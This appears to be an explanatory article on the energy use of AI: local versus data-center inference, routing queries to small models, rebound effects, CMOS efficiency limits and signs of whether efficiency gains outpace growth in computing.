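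A busy data center can use far less energy than a Mac for the same answer because it processes queries in batches. For the small model Qwen3-8B, the study's figures give about 15,100 joules on the Mac and 548 on an Nvidia B200 that handles 64 queries together, a 28-fold difference. The difference would still be almost fivefold if the Mac drew only 145 watts, Apple's maximum for a similar machine, and the B200's figure included the rest of the data center. Saad-Falcon and colleagues say most of the simulated saving comes from using smaller models, not from the Mac. A lab could get that saving in its own data center by sending easy questions to a small model, and labs already sell small models for this.

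Moving work to laptops could still help with a shortage of grid connections, because it would shift part of the demand from a few huge sites to millions of homes and offices that are already connected. But the laptops need a lot of memory, which is scarce, and Saad-Falcon and colleagues warn that high memory prices could slow the spread of larger local models.

A saving from routing also happens only once. Inference was about half of OpenAI's computing in 2025, so if energy use splits the same way, a 64.3% saving on inference would cut its total energy use by about 32%. At 2.3-fold growth a year, the lab would return to its old power use in less than six months.

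### Why long agent tasks are harder to move

The simulation covers single questions, but long agent sessions now dominate the traffic of commercial AI services. In the same team's small test of agents, the Mac used more energy per task than the server. The best model on the Mac solved 37.5% of command-line tasks and 14.2% of general-assistant tasks.

A router can safely send a task to the Mac only if the model there can finish it. With 80% accuracy, it would move at most

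command-line tasks: 0.80 × 37.5% = 30%

general-assistant tasks: 0.80 × 14.2% ≈ 11%

The energy saved in the data center would probably be smaller still, since the tasks a weak model can solve tend to be short. Wrongly choosing the weak model also wastes more work than it does with a single question, because an agent may work for many steps before it fails, and the large model then has to start again or read through everything the weak model did.

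Splitting each task between machines may work better than sending it whole to one. In Minions, an earlier project by the Stanford team, a cloud model breaks a question about long documents into small pieces, a local model works on them in parallel, and the cloud model combines the results. This kept 97.9% of the accuracy of GPT-4o, then a leading model, at 5.7 times lower cost. That figure measures money, not energy, and reading documents is easier to divide than writing a program, where each step depends on the last. Saad-Falcon and Narayan accept that the cloud is still better for coding and web-browsing agents.

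### Why cheaper AI can use more power

When a technology becomes more efficient, people often use more of it, and the extra use can cancel the saving. Economists call this the rebound effect. If it is large enough to raise total consumption, they call it the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who described it for coal in 1865. For AI the relation is

growth in power = growth in work ÷ growth in work per watt

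If the work labs get from each watt quadruples in a year, their power use falls only if their total work grows less than fourfold.

After the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025, John Quigley, a former head of Pennsylvania's environment department, wrote in the Kleinman Center's *Load Growth Irrational Exuberance Crashes into DeepSeek* that it had "demolished the justification" for a rapid expansion of gas power. He said the model might need as little as 2% of the usual chips and energy. He thought some demand forecasts were excessive, including Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's forecast that data centers would use up to 12% of US electricity by 2028, compared with 4.4% in 2023. Grid planners had also raised their five-year forecast of demand growth from 2.6% to 4.7%. Quigley expected cheaper AI to increase power use eventually, but not in the short to medium term.

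The increase came much sooner. OpenAI's power capacity tripled in the year DeepSeek-R1 came out. The PJM grid then fell short of its reserve target in two consecutive auctions. In November 2026, Morales (2026) reported in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* that the International Energy Agency forecast added demand about equal to Great Britain's total. Quigley was partly right about the forecasts, since utilities in PJM have lowered theirs for large users. But the utilities had counted many speculative projects, which is a different problem from overlooking efficient models.

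A reduction to 2% is a 50-fold saving, but computing capacity growing 3.3 times a year would have offset even that in a little over three years.

More recent figures also suggest that use is growing rapidly. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, June 2026) reported that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than supply. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and such spending has been quadrupling each year. The value of the coding agents that OpenAI's researchers use has recently doubled about every month, which can't continue for long because it would mean a 4,000-fold increase in a year.

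These figures don't prove that lower prices caused the growth. People also use AI more because it can do more, and use would probably have grown even if prices had stayed the same. Separating the two effects would require comparing similar users who faced different prices, but total demand matters more for the grid than what caused it.

A shortage of capacity makes a rebound more likely. If customers are already waiting for tokens, a lab that needs less power for each answer will use the spare power to serve them. The lab also earns more from each megawatt, so it can pay more for the next one.

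Demand could eventually level off, because people have only so many questions to ask a chatbot in a day. Agents, however, can work without anyone watching. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* gives the example of reading every scientific paper on a topic, which makes sense only when each reading is very cheap. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites an upper estimate that nearly 2 billion agents could soon exist if they ran on cheap models.

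### How much better chips can get

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated the most computing that a chip could ever do per joule if it used CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all of today's processors. A chip uses energy mainly to switch transistors and to charge the tiny wires between them:

energy per operation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per meter of wire × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

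The energy needed to send a signal along a wire depends on the square of the voltage and on the wire's capacitance, which is the amount of charge it takes up for each volt. Halving the voltage cuts this energy to a quarter, but if the voltage falls too far, transistors leak current and stop switching reliably. The energy is also hard to reduce because the capacitance of wires per meter has hardly changed since 2007.

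The researchers chose a plausible range for each quantity, such as 30 to 3,000 switches per operation and 0.1 to 0.6 volts, and drew random values from the ranges. The central result was 4.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per joule with 4-bit numbers. An H100's rating is for 16-bit numbers, which are four times as long and in theory need 4² = 16 times the energy:

limit with 16-bit numbers: 4.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> ÷ 16 ≈ 2.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> per joule

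H100: 10<sup>15</sup> per second ÷ 700 watts ≈ 1.4 × 10<sup>12</sup> per joule

room for improvement: about 207-fold

Improving 1.4-fold a year from 2023, chips would reach the limit in about 16 years, around 2039. The estimate is very uncertain. One standard deviation either way gives a range of about 40-fold to 1,000-fold improvement, or 11 to 21 years. Progress could also slow well before the limit. In its 2022 roadmap, the industry expected the spacing between transistors to shrink only from 48 nanometers to 38 by 2037.

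Physical limits therefore leave plenty of room for chips to become more efficient this decade, but not enough to keep up with current growth in computing. If chip efficiency has improved 1.4-fold a year since 2023, it can still improve about 75-fold. Single-site computing capacity grows that much in less than four years, so even a chip at the physical limit, available today, would hold a site's power use steady only until about 2030.

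Ho and colleagues' limit doesn't cover analog computing, optical computing, or reversible circuits, which recover energy that ordinary circuits lose as heat. It also applies only to the energy used per calculation, so an algorithm that gets the same answer with a tenth of the calculations still saves nine-tenths of the energy on any chip.

### What would show that efficiency was winning

Slower growth in power use wouldn't be enough, because a shortage would have the same effect. The two differ in what happens to output and prices:

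| | Efficiency is winning | Power is short |
|---|---|---|
| Labs' power use | Grows slowly or falls | Grows slowly |
| Amount of AI work done | Keeps growing fast | Slows down too |
| Prices of turbines and grid capacity | Fall | Stay high or rise |
| Sites with power | Some can't find a tenant | Tenants take them at once |

A reasonable threshold is the point where efficiency contributes more than half of the growth in computing. If computing keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, efficiency passes that threshold when power grows less than √3.3 ≈ 1.8-fold a year, or takes more than 14 months to double. For power use to stop growing, computing per watt would have to rise 3.3-fold a year instead of 1.4-fold.

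The power needed by the largest site may soon take more than 14 months to double, but for reasons other than better efficiency. On the plans Epoch AI tracks, the largest site's computing capacity rises from 1.1 million H100 equivalents in July 2026 to 3.7 million at Meta's Hyperion campus in January 2028. That is 3.4-fold growth in 18 months, and if chips improve at the usual rate, power would only about double. But computing capacity would be growing more slowly too, which fits a shortage, or a decision to spread work over several campuses, better than a gain in efficiency.

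A lab's total power is a better measure because it includes every campus. Dylan Patel expected OpenAI's power to grow from 2 GW to more than 5 GW in 2026, an increase of at least 2.5-fold, which is well above the 1.8-fold threshold.
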